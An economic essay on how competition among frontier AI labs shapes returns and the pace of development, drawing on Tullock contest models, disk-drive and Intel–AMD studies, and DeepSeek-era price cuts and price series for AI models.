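# Competition in the race to superintelligence: its effect on returns and on the pace of development

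## How competition affects returns and pace

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are racing to build it. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, once called these five the "finalists", pairing OpenAI with its backer Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek compete with them. All of these companies are frontier developers, or labs, which train models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

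Economists have long debated whether competition speeds up innovation or slows it down. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) survey the field in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* and find theoretical arguments on both sides and mixed evidence. The same question applies to the costly race to superintelligence. Rivals reduce what each lab can expect to earn, which should weaken its motive to race, but they also create a risk of falling behind, which should strengthen it. If lower earnings matter more, falling prices and a crowded market will slow AI development without anyone having planned it, but if the fear of falling behind matters more, labs can keep racing for years despite poor returns.

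### Prize, private return and pace

People who argue about competition between labs often confuse three quantities. The prize is the extra value that goes to whoever leads or reaches superintelligence first, beyond what every surviving competitor keeps. For example, if the leading lab earned $80 billion a year and each lab behind it earned $50 billion, the prize would be $30 billion a year. A lab's private return is what it can expect to earn after its costs, and this return may be a small part of the benefit to its customers. Pace is how fast frontier capability advances.

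Labs' earnings and the prize for leading can move in opposite directions. If a price war cuts the leader's earnings to $60 billion and every other lab's to $10 billion, every lab earns less than before, but the prize, meaning the gap between the leader's earnings and another lab's, grows from $30 billion to $50 billion.

The forum post *AGI companies won't profit from AGI* argues that competition will eliminate private returns from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. Once AI systems improve themselves, it argues, labs with similar chips and data will converge on much the same software, sell much the same product and compete their margins down to zero. Yet the post allows that a lab with AGI to itself for three to six months might earn enough to repay its investors. By contrast, *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, an essay by abundanist,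 dismisses a first-mover monopoly on superintelligence as "an optical illusion", while accepting that the race is real. Neither argument establishes how fast development will go, because labs act on what they expect to gain and what they think they stand to lose.

### What rivals take away

The argument that competition slows innovation goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter in 1943. In Griffith and Van Reenen's account, a firm must pay for research up front, so it will only do it if it expects a temporary profit advantage afterwards. If rivals can copy the result at once, the price falls to the cost of production and the advantage disappears. Governments grant patents to prevent this. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz wrote in 1980 that "ex post competition drives out ex ante competition". When firms foresee a price war after the invention, fewer of them can expect to recover the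 fixed cost of entering, so fewer enter and the industry does less research overall.

AI models look easy to copy, but imitation that arrives a few months late does the most harm to a lab that has stopped improving. In *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, thomaaaskirk argues that prices will fall to the cost of computing power once cheaper substitutes perform comparably. These substitutes are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, and distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. The post also points out that a lab that keeps improving can win customers on capability and never has to match that price.

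### What rivals add

Close rivals reduce a firm's present profit, so it has more to gain from getting ahead of them. Economists call this the escape-competition effect. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) built it into a model of two firms in *Competition and Innovation*. In their model, a firm's incentive to do research is the difference between its profit after an innovation and its profit before it. Competition can increase that incentive by reducing profit before the innovation more than profit after it.

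When two firms are level, price competition can lower their profits while increasing the reward for pulling ahead. In a simple example, a firm that is one step ahead earns a profit of 100. If two level firms collude fully, each earns 50, so pulling ahead is worth another 50. If they undercut each other down to cost, each earns nothing, so pulling ahead is worth 100, twice as much as under collusion.

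The same price war has the opposite effect on a firm that is already a step behind. That firm earns nothing now, and drawing level would bring it 50 under collusion but nothing under a price war. It still does some research, since a firm that draws level can then try to pull ahead, but it does less as competition gets fiercer, which Aghion and colleagues call the Schumpeterian effect. The result for a whole industry depends on how much of it is level and how much is trailing. In British data for 1973–1994, they found that innovation rose with competition at first and then fell. For AI, counting labs isn't enough to predict the effect of competition, because five labs within a few months of each other have quite different incentives from one leader and four stragglers.

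Kenneth Arrow made a related point in 1962 by comparing a monopolist with a firm in a competitive market. Suppose an invention would bring either of them a profit of 100. The monopolist already earns 60, which the new profit would replace, so it gains only 40. The competitive firm earns almost nothing beforehand, so it gains almost the full 100. By this argument, known as Arrow's replacement effect, a lone developer that is already profitable would have less reason to hurry than one facing competition.

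Arrow's monopolist faced no threat from newcomers. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analyzed what happens when there is one. Suppose a monopoly earns a profit of 100, and two firms sharing the market earn 30 each. A newcomer gains 30 by inventing, while an incumbent that invents first avoids a fall from 100 to 30, so it will pay up to 70. Their result applies to inventions too modest to drive the old firm out of the market, which is not how most people describe superintelligence. Still, it shows that an incumbent may spend on an invention only to protect its existing profit.

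Much of such a newcomer's gain would come at the incumbent's expense. This part of the gain, called business stealing, adds nothing to the total, but the firm still counts it as income and so spends more on research than firms would choose if they decided together. Competitors also benefit from research they did not pay for, which pushes firms to spend too little. Griffith and Van Reenen report that most empirical studies find this second effect to be larger, so society gets too little research. Those studies cover ordinary industries, and it would be rash to apply their finding to a technology whose developers talk openly about catastrophe.

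### The Tullock contest

A simple model quantifies these opposing forces. Gordon Tullock developed it to study rent-seeking, in which several parties spend money to win one valuable favour, such as a monopoly licence. Economists call the value of the favour a rent. Corchón's survey, *The theory of contests*, applies the same model to lawsuits, wars and patents. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses Tullock's rule in its main example of how two AI developers divide profits.

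Each of *n* equal rivals chooses a sum *x* to spend. Its chance of winning the prize *V* is its share of all the spending, so a lab that puts up a fifth of the money has a fifth of the chance. The money is gone whether it wins or loses. Its expected profit is therefore:

(*x* / total spending) × *V* − *x*

A lab keeps adding dollars until the last one buys exactly a dollar's worth of extra chance. One more dollar raises the chance of winning by the rivals' spending divided by the square of total spending. When everybody spends the same *x*, the condition becomes *V*(*n*−1)*x* / (*nx*)² = 1, which gives:

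*x* = (*n*−1)*V* / *n*²

Together the rivals spend (*n*−1)*V*/*n*, and each expects a profit of *V*/*n*². For a prize of $1,000 billion the formulas give these figures, in billions of dollars:

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 3 | 222 | 667 | 111 |
| 5 | 160 | 800 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 10 |

Increasing the number of competing labs from two to five cuts each lab's expected profit by 84% and its spending by 36%. Total spending still rises by 60%, so a fall in a single lab's budget does not mean that competition has made the race less intense.

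Rent dissipation occurs when competitors use up the value of a prize by spending to win it. Here, two rivals together spend half the value of the prize, and five spend four-fifths. All of that spending is business stealing, because a lab can raise its chance of winning only by lowering the others' chances. A single owner of all five labs would spend nothing and keep the $1,000 billion.

The share of the prize lost to competition depends heavily on how decisive money is. The general version of Tullock's model raises each lab's spending to a power before calculating the shares. With a power of one half, extra money helps only a little, and five rivals each spend $80 billion and expect a profit of $120 billion. The formulas in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) imply that with a power of 1.25 the same five expect no profit, and with a power of 2 or more even two rivals spend the full value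 of the prize. If contestants move in turn and see what earlier ones spent, a handful of them is enough to bring total spending close to the value of the prize, according to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018). A race made up of successive battles wastes less. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that total effort in such a race always stays below the value of the prize, partly because contestants who fall behind become discouraged. Real people seem to spend more than the formulas predict. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites many experiments in which players frequently spent more in total than the prize was worth.

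Sharing the prize among several winners does not necessarily reduce competition. *A Partially Exclusive Rent-Seeking Contest* (Leppälä, 2021) finds that total effort peaks when about half of the contestants can expect to win. By that result, a market with room for two or three of five labs might draw more spending than a market with room for one.

In the basic model, a smaller prize reduces spending, which supports the view that low returns would slow the race. If *V* is halved to $500 billion, five rivals spend $80 billion each, half as much as before. The drop is larger if costs climb steeply with effort. With the quadratic costs in *Success functions in large contests* (2024), half the prize means half the effort and a quarter of the spending. Some labs might also leave. In Corchón's version with free entry, contestants keep arriving until the expected profit equals what they could earn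 elsewhere. If that is $40 billion, a prize of $1,000 billion supports five rivals, who spend $800 billion in total, while a prize of $500 billion supports only three, who spend $333 billion.

The prize could also shrink for only one lab. Corchón's formulas for unequal rivals imply that if four labs value winning at $1,000 billion and a fifth values it at $500 billion, the fifth spends nothing. The other four then raise their budgets from $160 billion to $187.5 billion each, so total spending falls only slightly, from $800 billion to $750 billion.

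### When losing has a cost

So far a lab that loses is out of pocket for what it spent and otherwise no worse off. That is probably too kind. A lab that falls behind may lose its existing customers and its best researchers to whoever won. Write *L* for this loss. A lab now compares winning *V* with losing *L*, so the stake is the distance between them, *V* + *L*, and each rival spends:

*x* = (*n*−1)(*V* + *L*) / *n*²

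If five labs again compete, but the prize is $500 billion and the loss is $500 billion, the stake is still $1,000 billion, as it was with a prize of $1,000 billion and no loss. Each lab therefore spends the same $160 billion. But it now has a one-in-five chance of gaining $500 billion and a four-in-five chance of losing $500 billion, and it spends the $160 billion either way, so on average it loses $460 billion.

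The lab would stay in the race because, in this example, a lab that quits also falls behind and is certain to lose $500 billion. Racing is $40 billion better than quitting, the same margin as in the original contest. Halving the prize doesn't change spending, because the fear of losing makes up the difference.

The example depends on that assumption about quitters. If a lab could escape the loss by leaving, it would leave, and the race would shrink. So the losses that sustain a race are the ones a lab suffers whether or not it competes, such as customers moving to a better model. Bankruptcy from the costs of racing doesn't sustain the race, because a lab can avoid it by not taking on those costs. When contestants cannot leave, punishments can produce more effort than prizes. *Optimal allocations of prizes and punishments in Tullock contests* (Sela, 2020) shows that an organiser who wants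 the most total effort should then put the whole budget into one punishment and offer no prize.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents a model that adds a danger of catastrophe and reaches a similar result, which suggests that the expected loss of $460 billion is not just an artifact of the Tullock arithmetic. In that model, once the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. The Tullock arithmetic leaves out the danger of catastrophe. It covers only what *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls the contest part of the incentive to race, not impatience or the risk that one lab's speed imposes on others.

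### Spending is not pace

None of these formulas includes the pace of development. Estimating it from $800 billion of total spending requires knowing what the money buys and whether five labs make different discoveries or duplicate each other's.

Suppose a lab's rate of discovery grows with the square root of its spending, so that going twice as fast costs four times as much. Aghion and colleagues assume the same relationship. When the field grows from two labs to five, each lab's budget falls from $250 billion to $160 billion, and each becomes 20% slower. If every lab finds different things and they all learn from each other, the five together make progress at twice the rate of the two. If they all duplicate one another's work, the frontier advances only as fast as a single lab, which is 20% slower than before. Total spending rises from $500 billion to $800 billion in either case. AI presumably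 falls somewhere in between, but the contest model doesn't determine where.

If labs competing for the same chips and engineers mainly bid up prices and salaries, some of the money they spend may add nothing to research. Competition can also speed up development without any increase in total spending. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. In that model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

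## Disk drives and microprocessors: two earlier races

In theory, competition can either increase or reduce innovation, so economists have tried to measure its effect in particular industries. Hard disk drives and computer processors are good industries to study because their products went out of date within a few years and improvements were easy to measure.

Economists cannot rerun an industry's history with one competitor missing, so they build a model of how firms and buyers decide. They choose the costs and preferences that make the model reproduce what happened, then change one feature and simulate the industry again. The results, called counterfactuals, are reliable only if the model is.

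### Why established disk-drive makers moved late

Clayton Christensen made the disk-drive industry famous among business scholars. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he recalls a friend's advice to study these companies because they were "the closest things to fruit flies" in business. Drives shrank from 14-inch disks to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5 inches, and each new size brought in new manufacturers. Only about half of the firms making one size moved on to the next, typically two years after the newcomers.

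In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) attributes at least 57% of this gap to cannibalization, the loss of a firm's existing sales to its own new product. This is Arrow's replacement effect in the disk-drive industry. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Igami (2013) puts the share at 51% and describes the calculation in detail.

The data come from trade reports that recorded the world's disk-drive makers year by year. Igami focuses on the switch from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers between 1981 and 1998. The whole industry knew the smaller drive was coming, and each firm had to decide when to pay for developing it and building assembly lines. Igami uses sales data to estimate how readily buyers swapped one size for the other and what each cost to make. These estimates give the profit a firm could expect with any number of rivals. Igami then infers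 the cost of switching from what firms did, since switching must have been expensive if few of them switched when profits looked good.

In the model, the share of newcomers making the new drive averaged 10.3 percentage points higher than the share of established firms. To remove cannibalization, the working paper splits each established firm into two independent companies, one selling old drives and the other free to develop new ones, and the gap falls to 5.3 points. When firms instead ignore the effect of their own moves on their rivals, the gap widens to 16.5 points. Established firms had therefore hurried somewhat, because moving early made the market less attractive to the firms that came next. They still moved later than newcomers, despite a large cost advantage.

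The number of rivals mattered a great deal to firms that had not yet switched. The estimated chance that an established firm would switch in a given year peaked at 37% around 1988 and then dropped to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drive, and another could not expect to recover its costs. Crowding stopped latecomers from joining, but by 1998 no firm that made only the old drives was left. Four of the seven established firms and three of the ten newcomers making 3.5-inch drives at the peak survived. Survival also depended on cheap manufacturing. In *Industry Dynamics of Offshoring* (2018), Igami finds that almost all the survivors in the industry had moved production to low-cost countries.

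The industry did badly out of this race. The working paper estimates that by 1998 firms had spent $39.5 billion on entering and switching, earned $9.4 billion in profits from selling drives and recovered $20 billion when they left, all discounted to 1981. Manufacturers therefore lost about $10 billion, before counting what the survivors earned later, while buyers gained $127.7 billion. The spending figure is inferred from firms' behaviour and has no margin of error, so it is a rough guide. Still, the result looks much like the rent dissipation in Tullock's contest.

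One of Igami's simulations limits the number of competitors by law. Rodime, a Scottish manufacturer, obtained a patent on the idea of a 3.5-inch drive in 1986, though the courts later rejected some of its claims. Igami simulates a rule, announced in advance, that allows only the first firms to adopt the new drive to make it. Seven established firms adopt it at once in 1981, and no others can follow. Spending on entry and switching falls by 65%, and manufacturers gain almost $9 billion instead of losing $10 billion. Buyers lose $18 billion. The rule makes the race far more profitable and also leads firms to adopt the new drive earlier, because they have only one chance to enter. Society gains very slightly over the period to 1998, but that gain disappears when later years are included.

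Makers of liquid crystal displays had a similar experience. In *Welfare Gains from Product and Process Innovations* (2026), Igami and three co-authors find that investment in better panels between 2001 and 2011 was worthwhile for society, but competition left most of the firms with negligible gains.

### From a dozen disk-drive makers to three

The number of global disk-drive manufacturers kept falling, from a dozen in 1996 to three by 2016, the period covered in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020). *Mergers and innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2021) examines the last drop, from five firms to three in 2012.

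Igami and Uetake find that innovation rises with the number of competing firms and then levels off, without the clear decline of an inverted U. The height and shape of this plateau vary over time and with how productive the firms are. A merger between two of many rivals therefore barely affects innovation, but one that leaves a near-monopoly can slow it considerably.

Their counterfactuals vary the point at which a competition authority starts to block mergers. A lenient authority lets the industry concentrate, which weakens price competition. But Igami (2019) points out in a set of slides that it also gives firms a reason to enter and invest, because they can hope to sell themselves later. The published paper concludes that the usual practice of blocking mergers once three or fewer firms remain strikes about the right balance. In a draft four years earlier, Igami and Uetake (2016) had put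 the best threshold at five or fewer. The plateau appears in both versions, so it seems more reliable than the policy advice drawn from it.

One industry with a dozen firms provides little data, and its technology and demand kept changing. A model of this kind can also have several equilibria, meaning several patterns of behaviour that fit the same costs and preferences. Lecture notes on *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* list all three problems. Igami and Uetake make the model manageable by assuming that firms act one at a time in random order, although real firms do not take turns.

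### Intel with and without AMD

Between 1993 and 2004, Intel and AMD sold 95% of personal-computer processors, and performance doubled roughly every seven quarters. Intel spent 11% of its revenue on research, and AMD spent 20%. They licensed their technology to each other, so neither got very far ahead.

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, estimate that Intel would have innovated 4.2% faster if AMD had never existed. They fitted a model to quarterly data on prices, quality, costs, sales and research, then simulated the industry under other conditions. In the table, a step is one fixed improvement in the best available chip, and profits are the industry's discounted total.

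| Market | Steps per quarter | Average price | Research per quarter | Total profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 0.599 | $194 | $830 million | $408 billion |
| Intel alone | 0.624 | $297 | $1,672 million | $567 billion |
| Two firms as strong as Intel | 0.501 | $147 | $652 million | $400 billion |
| The same two, unable to copy | 0.438 | $158 | $486 million | $382 billion |

Buyers would have been $12 billion a year worse off without AMD, because slightly better chips would not have made up for much higher prices. Competition from AMD lowered the industry's profits by 28% and its rate of innovation by only 4%. The table also shows that research spending can be only loosely connected to the pace of improvement. Without AMD, Intel spends twice as much on research as the two companies do together, but the best chip improves only 4.2% faster. Part of the reason is that when two firms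 are level, both attempt the next step, and the best chip improves if either succeeds.

Processors do not wear out, so even a monopolist, which would normally have little reason to hurry, must keep improving them to sell more. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements, so Intel was competing with its own past sales and had to offer something clearly better than the chip the buyer already owned. Without AMD, Intel could also have charged for most of the improvement. Price competition from AMD gave buyers more of that value, which made research less rewarding for Intel.

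Goettler and Gordon test this explanation by making the firms set prices as if today's sales had no effect on tomorrow's demand. Two firms then innovate slightly faster than one. Two firms also innovate faster if enough first-time buyers keep arriving, because a monopolist can sell to them without improving on the chips that others already own. The same happens if customers care a lot about quality and little about price, but Intel's customers were far from having such preferences.

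In the simulations, innovation leaves Intel and AMD with combined profits 13% lower than if neither could improve its chips, while buyers gain 66%. Each company keeps investing largely to take sales from the other, and this motive can sustain the race even though it makes both of them poorer.

In the model, the prize for leading is smaller when firms can copy each other. With copying at the estimated level, leading rather than trailing is worth $75 billion to one of two equally strong firms. Without copying, it is worth over $300 billion, although the difference in the firms' current profits is about the same. A firm that can catch up later has less to lose from falling behind now, so it competes less hard. Without copying, the larger prize makes both firms compete fiercely at first, until one falls so far behind that it gives up research and the leader eases off. That is why the last row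 of the table has the lowest long-run rate. Innovation is fastest in between, with copying at 40% of its estimated strength, where two equal firms innovate 11% faster than a monopolist.

### What is left of the inverted U

Both industries are relevant to the inverted U that Aghion and colleagues found in British data, in which innovation rises and then falls as competition increases. They measured innovation by the patents the firms obtained in the United States, and competition by how far prices exceeded costs. They also found, as their model predicted, that the technological gap between leaders and followers widened with competition, and that the curve was steeper in industries whose firms were closely matched.

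Goettler and Gordon object to Aghion and colleagues' assumption that a firm can get at most one step ahead, which gives a leader no reason to do research. In Goettler and Gordon's model, leaders keep investing. For goods that buyers use up, level and trailing firms respond to tighter competition as Aghion and colleagues predicted, but the leader also innovates faster and the inverted U disappears. For durable goods, the trailing firm does more research instead of less. These results undermine the explanation for the British data, but they don't refute the data themselves, which cover many industries.

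Patents may also be a poor measure of innovation. *Patents as Indicators of Innovation* (2026), by Igami and three co-authors, finds that patent counts and citations for liquid crystal displays fail to predict the new products and manufacturing processes that firms introduced. Igami cites the economist Wesley Cohen's separate objection that innovation itself changes how many firms an industry has, so a correlation between the two may be weak evidence of how competition affects innovation.

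Evidence from a cartel gives some support to the rising half of the curve. Panel manufacturers fixed prices between 2001 and 2006, and preliminary estimates by Igami and co-authors in *Collusion and Innovation* suggest that the cartel reduced their incentive to innovate. This fits the escape-competition effect. Together, the studies make it unlikely that a single curve applies to every industry. The effect of one more competitor depends on what buyers already own, how easily rivals copy and how close they are to each other.

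### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like disk-drive makers, frontier developers sell products that become outdated quickly, and most of their costs come before the first sale. Disk-drive makers kept going through years of thin margins, and those that refused to switch to newer technology disappeared anyway. If labs behave the same way, poor returns would discourage new entrants long before they stopped the firms already racing.

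Cannibalization should be weaker at a lab whose whole business is AI than at a company such as Google, which has search advertising to protect. Igami's results imply that Google has reason to hesitate because of the risk to its advertising, but also to hurry in case a rival pre-empts it.

The Intel result applies less well to AI. Most customers rent access by the month or by the amount they use, so they do not own an old model that a new one must displace. New customers are also still entering the market. Under those conditions, Goettler and Gordon's model tends to show faster innovation with two firms than with one, so their study is weak evidence that a lone AI developer would move faster. Open-weight models are an exception. Anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it, so they compete with later models much as old processors competed with new ones.

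Intel and AMD shared technology under licence, whereas an AI developer can often learn from a rival's model without permission. In the economic model of the processor industry, easier copying makes a lead less valuable and keeps trailing firms in the race. The same may be true of AI, as long as copying stays quick.

Software that improves its own development could work in the opposite direction. Better disk drives did not help engineers design the next ones. Faster processors did, but any competitor could buy them. A lab can keep its best AI model for its own researchers, and its lead might then grow by itself. Neither model of the earlier races includes this feedback. The closest case is the processor race without copying, where a lead is worth four times as much and the loser eventually gives up. The winner then slows down, which a self-improving system might not do.

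Neither study includes any danger to outsiders. When disk-drive makers spent too much, their investors lost money and computer buyers got cheaper storage. A lab that rushes could contribute to a catastrophe for people outside the market, and most of that harm, the hazard externality, would not appear in its accounts. In Goettler and Gordon's simulations, a planner who weighs only profits and benefits to buyers would have improved processors 45% faster than Intel and AMD did, but a planner who also weighed a risk of catastrophe could easily prefer a slower pace.

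## DeepSeek and the falling price of AI models

The leading AI developers got their biggest shock from an imitator in January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI had released its first one four months earlier. DeepSeek charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price for R1, and published the model's trained parameters and a paper on how it was trained.

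Osawa reported in *DeepSeek’s Success Contrasts With China AI Startups’ Struggles* that the release shook Silicon Valley and Wall Street. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors doubted that labs would keep needing so many chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares at the time, so there is no comparable figure for investors' view of the labs' own earnings.

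### How imitation reaches a leader's income

Imitators save first on experiments, because they can read which of a leading lab's ideas worked and skip the many that failed. If so, followers should spend a smaller share of their research computing on experiments and a larger share on the final training run. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, tested this prediction using the listing documents of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). MiniMax fitted the prediction and Zhipu did not, and with only three companies in the comparison, Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive.

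Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, saves more money. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. A leading company that sells access to the public cannot easily prevent this, because an imitator sending many questions looks much like any other heavy user.

Open weights bring the price down because any cloud company can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. The company did not pay to train the model, so it can charge little more than the cost of its computers. The leading lab then has to compete with a price that includes nothing for research.

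Customers can also switch providers easily. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur point to routing tools that let a business send the same request to any provider, which removes most of the work of switching.

A leader loses less to imitators the longer they take to catch up. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The lag matters less for simpler work. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared models by price and by score on a science test. Open models offered the best value at low and moderate cost, while closed models mostly held the top scores. By July 2026, *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) described Chinese models as competitive with American ones on capability and much cheaper.

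### The Chinese price war

The price war in China started before R1. According to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026), DeepSeek set off a 92% fall in API prices in 2024. These are the prices customers pay to send requests from their software to a model, usually charged per token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a word. The fall forced Zhipu and MiniMax to change their business models before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

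Zhipu's and MiniMax's accounts give a rare view of what developers earn under hard price competition. The Star's *What Zhipu and MiniMax’s first post-IPO earnings say* (2026) reports that Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was $104.8 million and MiniMax's was $79 million. Both had more than doubled in a year. Zhipu got 85% of its revenue from installing models on customers' own machines, at a margin of 59%, and MiniMax got 71% from consumer apps, such as a video generator and an AI companion. China Innovation Watch put their losses at over $10 for every $1 of revenue, but it made that calculation before the full accounts for 2025 came out, so the ratio for that year may be lower. A developer can make a healthy margin on each sale and still lose heavily overall, because that margin excludes research costs.

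The essay *Part II* attributes thin margins in China to competition that drives prices towards zero and to big platforms that bundle and subsidize AI. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* finds that most of the revenue from Chinese AI models goes to cloud infrastructure. Alibaba's cloud service, for example, sells access to the DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax models alongside its own.

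Investors kept buying shares in these companies anyway. MiniMax's shares nearly tripled after its listing, valuing the company at about $40 billion, or 180 times its expected revenue over the next twelve months, according to MBI Deep Dives' *AI Economics in the East*. Such a valuation makes sense only if investors expect much better profits later, and it lets a developer with poor returns raise money for more research.

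*Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* reports, citing insiders, that some Chinese labs were raising both prices and sales volumes in 2026. One insider compared the change to switching from cheap liquor to Moutai, an expensive brand, and accepted that some customers would leave. People who work at or invest in these labs have an interest in promoting this account, but the growth in the labs' published revenues is consistent with it.

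### What the price series measure

Published estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from 7% a year to many times that, mostly because they measure different things. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score. Gundlach and colleagues calculate the cost of running a test on each model. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studies list prices across the whole market.

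| Measure | Source | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost of a fixed test score | Roodman | Since 2023 | Falls 13-fold |
| Cost of running a test, at equal scores | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024–November 2025 | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
| Cost of running a test on the best model | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024–November 2025 | Rises 3- to 18-fold |
| List price per token, adjusted for capability | Zhu | January 2025–July 2026 | Falls 40% |
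| List price per token of models already on sale | Zhu | January 2025–July 2026 | Falls 7% |
| Average list price per token, unadjusted | Zhu | January 2025–July 2026 | Rises 7% |

The 13-fold figure comes from five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, for instance, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a science exam for about $0.30 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well in mid-2026 for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. A buyer gets the full saving only by switching to the cheapest model each time a new one appears. According to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, Epoch AI acknowledges that labs can also tune their models to well-known tests. Savings on ordinary work may therefore be smaller.

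Gundlach and colleagues multiply the price of a token by the number of tokens that a model uses on the test. Token prices alone leave out part of the cost, since newer models often write much longer chains of reasoning. These longer chains also explain how the best model can become more expensive to run while any given score becomes cheaper to achieve.

Zhu's figures are the closest to what sellers charge. From January 2025 to July 2026 the average price of a token hardly changed, but customers got a much better model for that price. The 40% estimate is uncertain (the range is 10% to 59%) and uses list prices, which leave out discounts. The adjusted price fell in steps as new models appeared. R1 accounts for about a third of the drop in February 2025. The largest drop came that September, mostly from OpenAI's small models GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini. The adjusted price did not fall from January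 to July 2026.

None of these series establishes what a completed task costs. Zhu's August 2026 version included an estimate of that cost, but the November revision withdraws it. The data on how many tokens each model needs came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so they cannot show whether that number is rising or falling.

### The price cuts of 2025 and 2026

In Zhu's data, models rarely change price once they are on sale. OpenAI made exceptions, including an 80% cut to the price of o3 in June 2025, to $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. Until then, Google's Gemini had been much cheaper at similar performance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today*.

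On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its smallest GPT-5.6 model, by 80% and the price of the mid-sized Terra by 20%. NDTV's *OpenAI Cuts AI Model Prices By Up To 80%* links the cuts to cheaper Chinese rivals and to businesses' worries about their AI bills. Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* reports that three weeks later OpenAI lowered the price of the larger Sol for three months, from $5 to $4 for input and from $30 to $20 for output.

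Anthropic lowered its price by releasing a new model. Opus 5 cost $5 and $25, and its successor, Opus 5.5, costs $4 and $20, the same price OpenAI was charging for the discounted Sol. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 matches its premium model Fable 5.1 on much of the work. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50.

Competition seems to be pushing prices down, but OpenAI also credits efficiency gains, some of which came from GPT-5.6 improving code during the company's development work.

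### From falling prices to falling returns

Whether a price cut hurts a lab depends on its costs and sales. Suppose a lab sells a million answers at $1 each, and each costs it 50 cents in computing, so it earns $500,000. If the cost falls to 10 cents and the price to 20 cents, the lab earns 10 cents an answer and must sell five million to earn the same amount. If the price falls to 20 cents but the cost stays at 50, the lab loses 30 cents on each answer, and selling more increases its loss.

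Gundlach and colleagues try to separate the two causes by comparing open and closed models. They assume that competing hosts sell open models at close to cost, so any faster fall in closed-model prices would reflect shrinking margins. On the science test, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year with closed models included and 4.6-fold among open models alone, which leaves a factor of only about 1.2 for competition. On a mathematics test, the falls were 11.7-fold and 4.7-fold, which leaves a factor of 2.5. On both tests, cheaper hardware contributed a factor of about 1.4, and better methods contributed the most, a factor of a little over 3.

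The estimates for open and closed models have wide, overlapping margins of error, so the effect of competition could be close to zero. Closed labs may also have learned faster than others how to build small models, which would produce the same pattern in these data. Still, most of the fall in prices up to November 2025 probably came from lower costs and did not reduce the labs' profit margins.

However, a model that is cheaper to run may cost more to train. Developers can train a small model for longer, or distil a large one into it, until it performs as well as a model that costs more to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that making a model ten times cheaper to run takes ten to a hundred times as much computing in training. A lab can therefore keep its margin on each answer while its return on the whole investment falls.

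Leading labs also charge extra for capabilities that no other lab can yet offer. Epoch AI's figures show the cost of a new capability falling by about 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites one explanation from the Epoch report, that new capabilities carry a scarcity premium until competition and better engineering erode it.

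AI models can differ enormously in cost. On a set of long programming tasks, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) estimates the cost per solved task at $19 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 and $838 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model. Most of that money went on failed attempts, and the estimate does not show that anyone would pay it. Anthropic's lead in sales to businesses and software developers is better evidence that customers will pay a premium, since NDTV places its prices at the costlier end of the market.

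Sales volumes are the least certain part. After an 80% price cut, customers must use Luna five times as much for OpenAI to earn the same revenue. The Paypers (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its price cuts had increased usage and that it might make more cuts, but gives no figure for the increase. A company seeking new funding would want to describe its price cuts as successful, though it would have little reason to consider more if they had failed.

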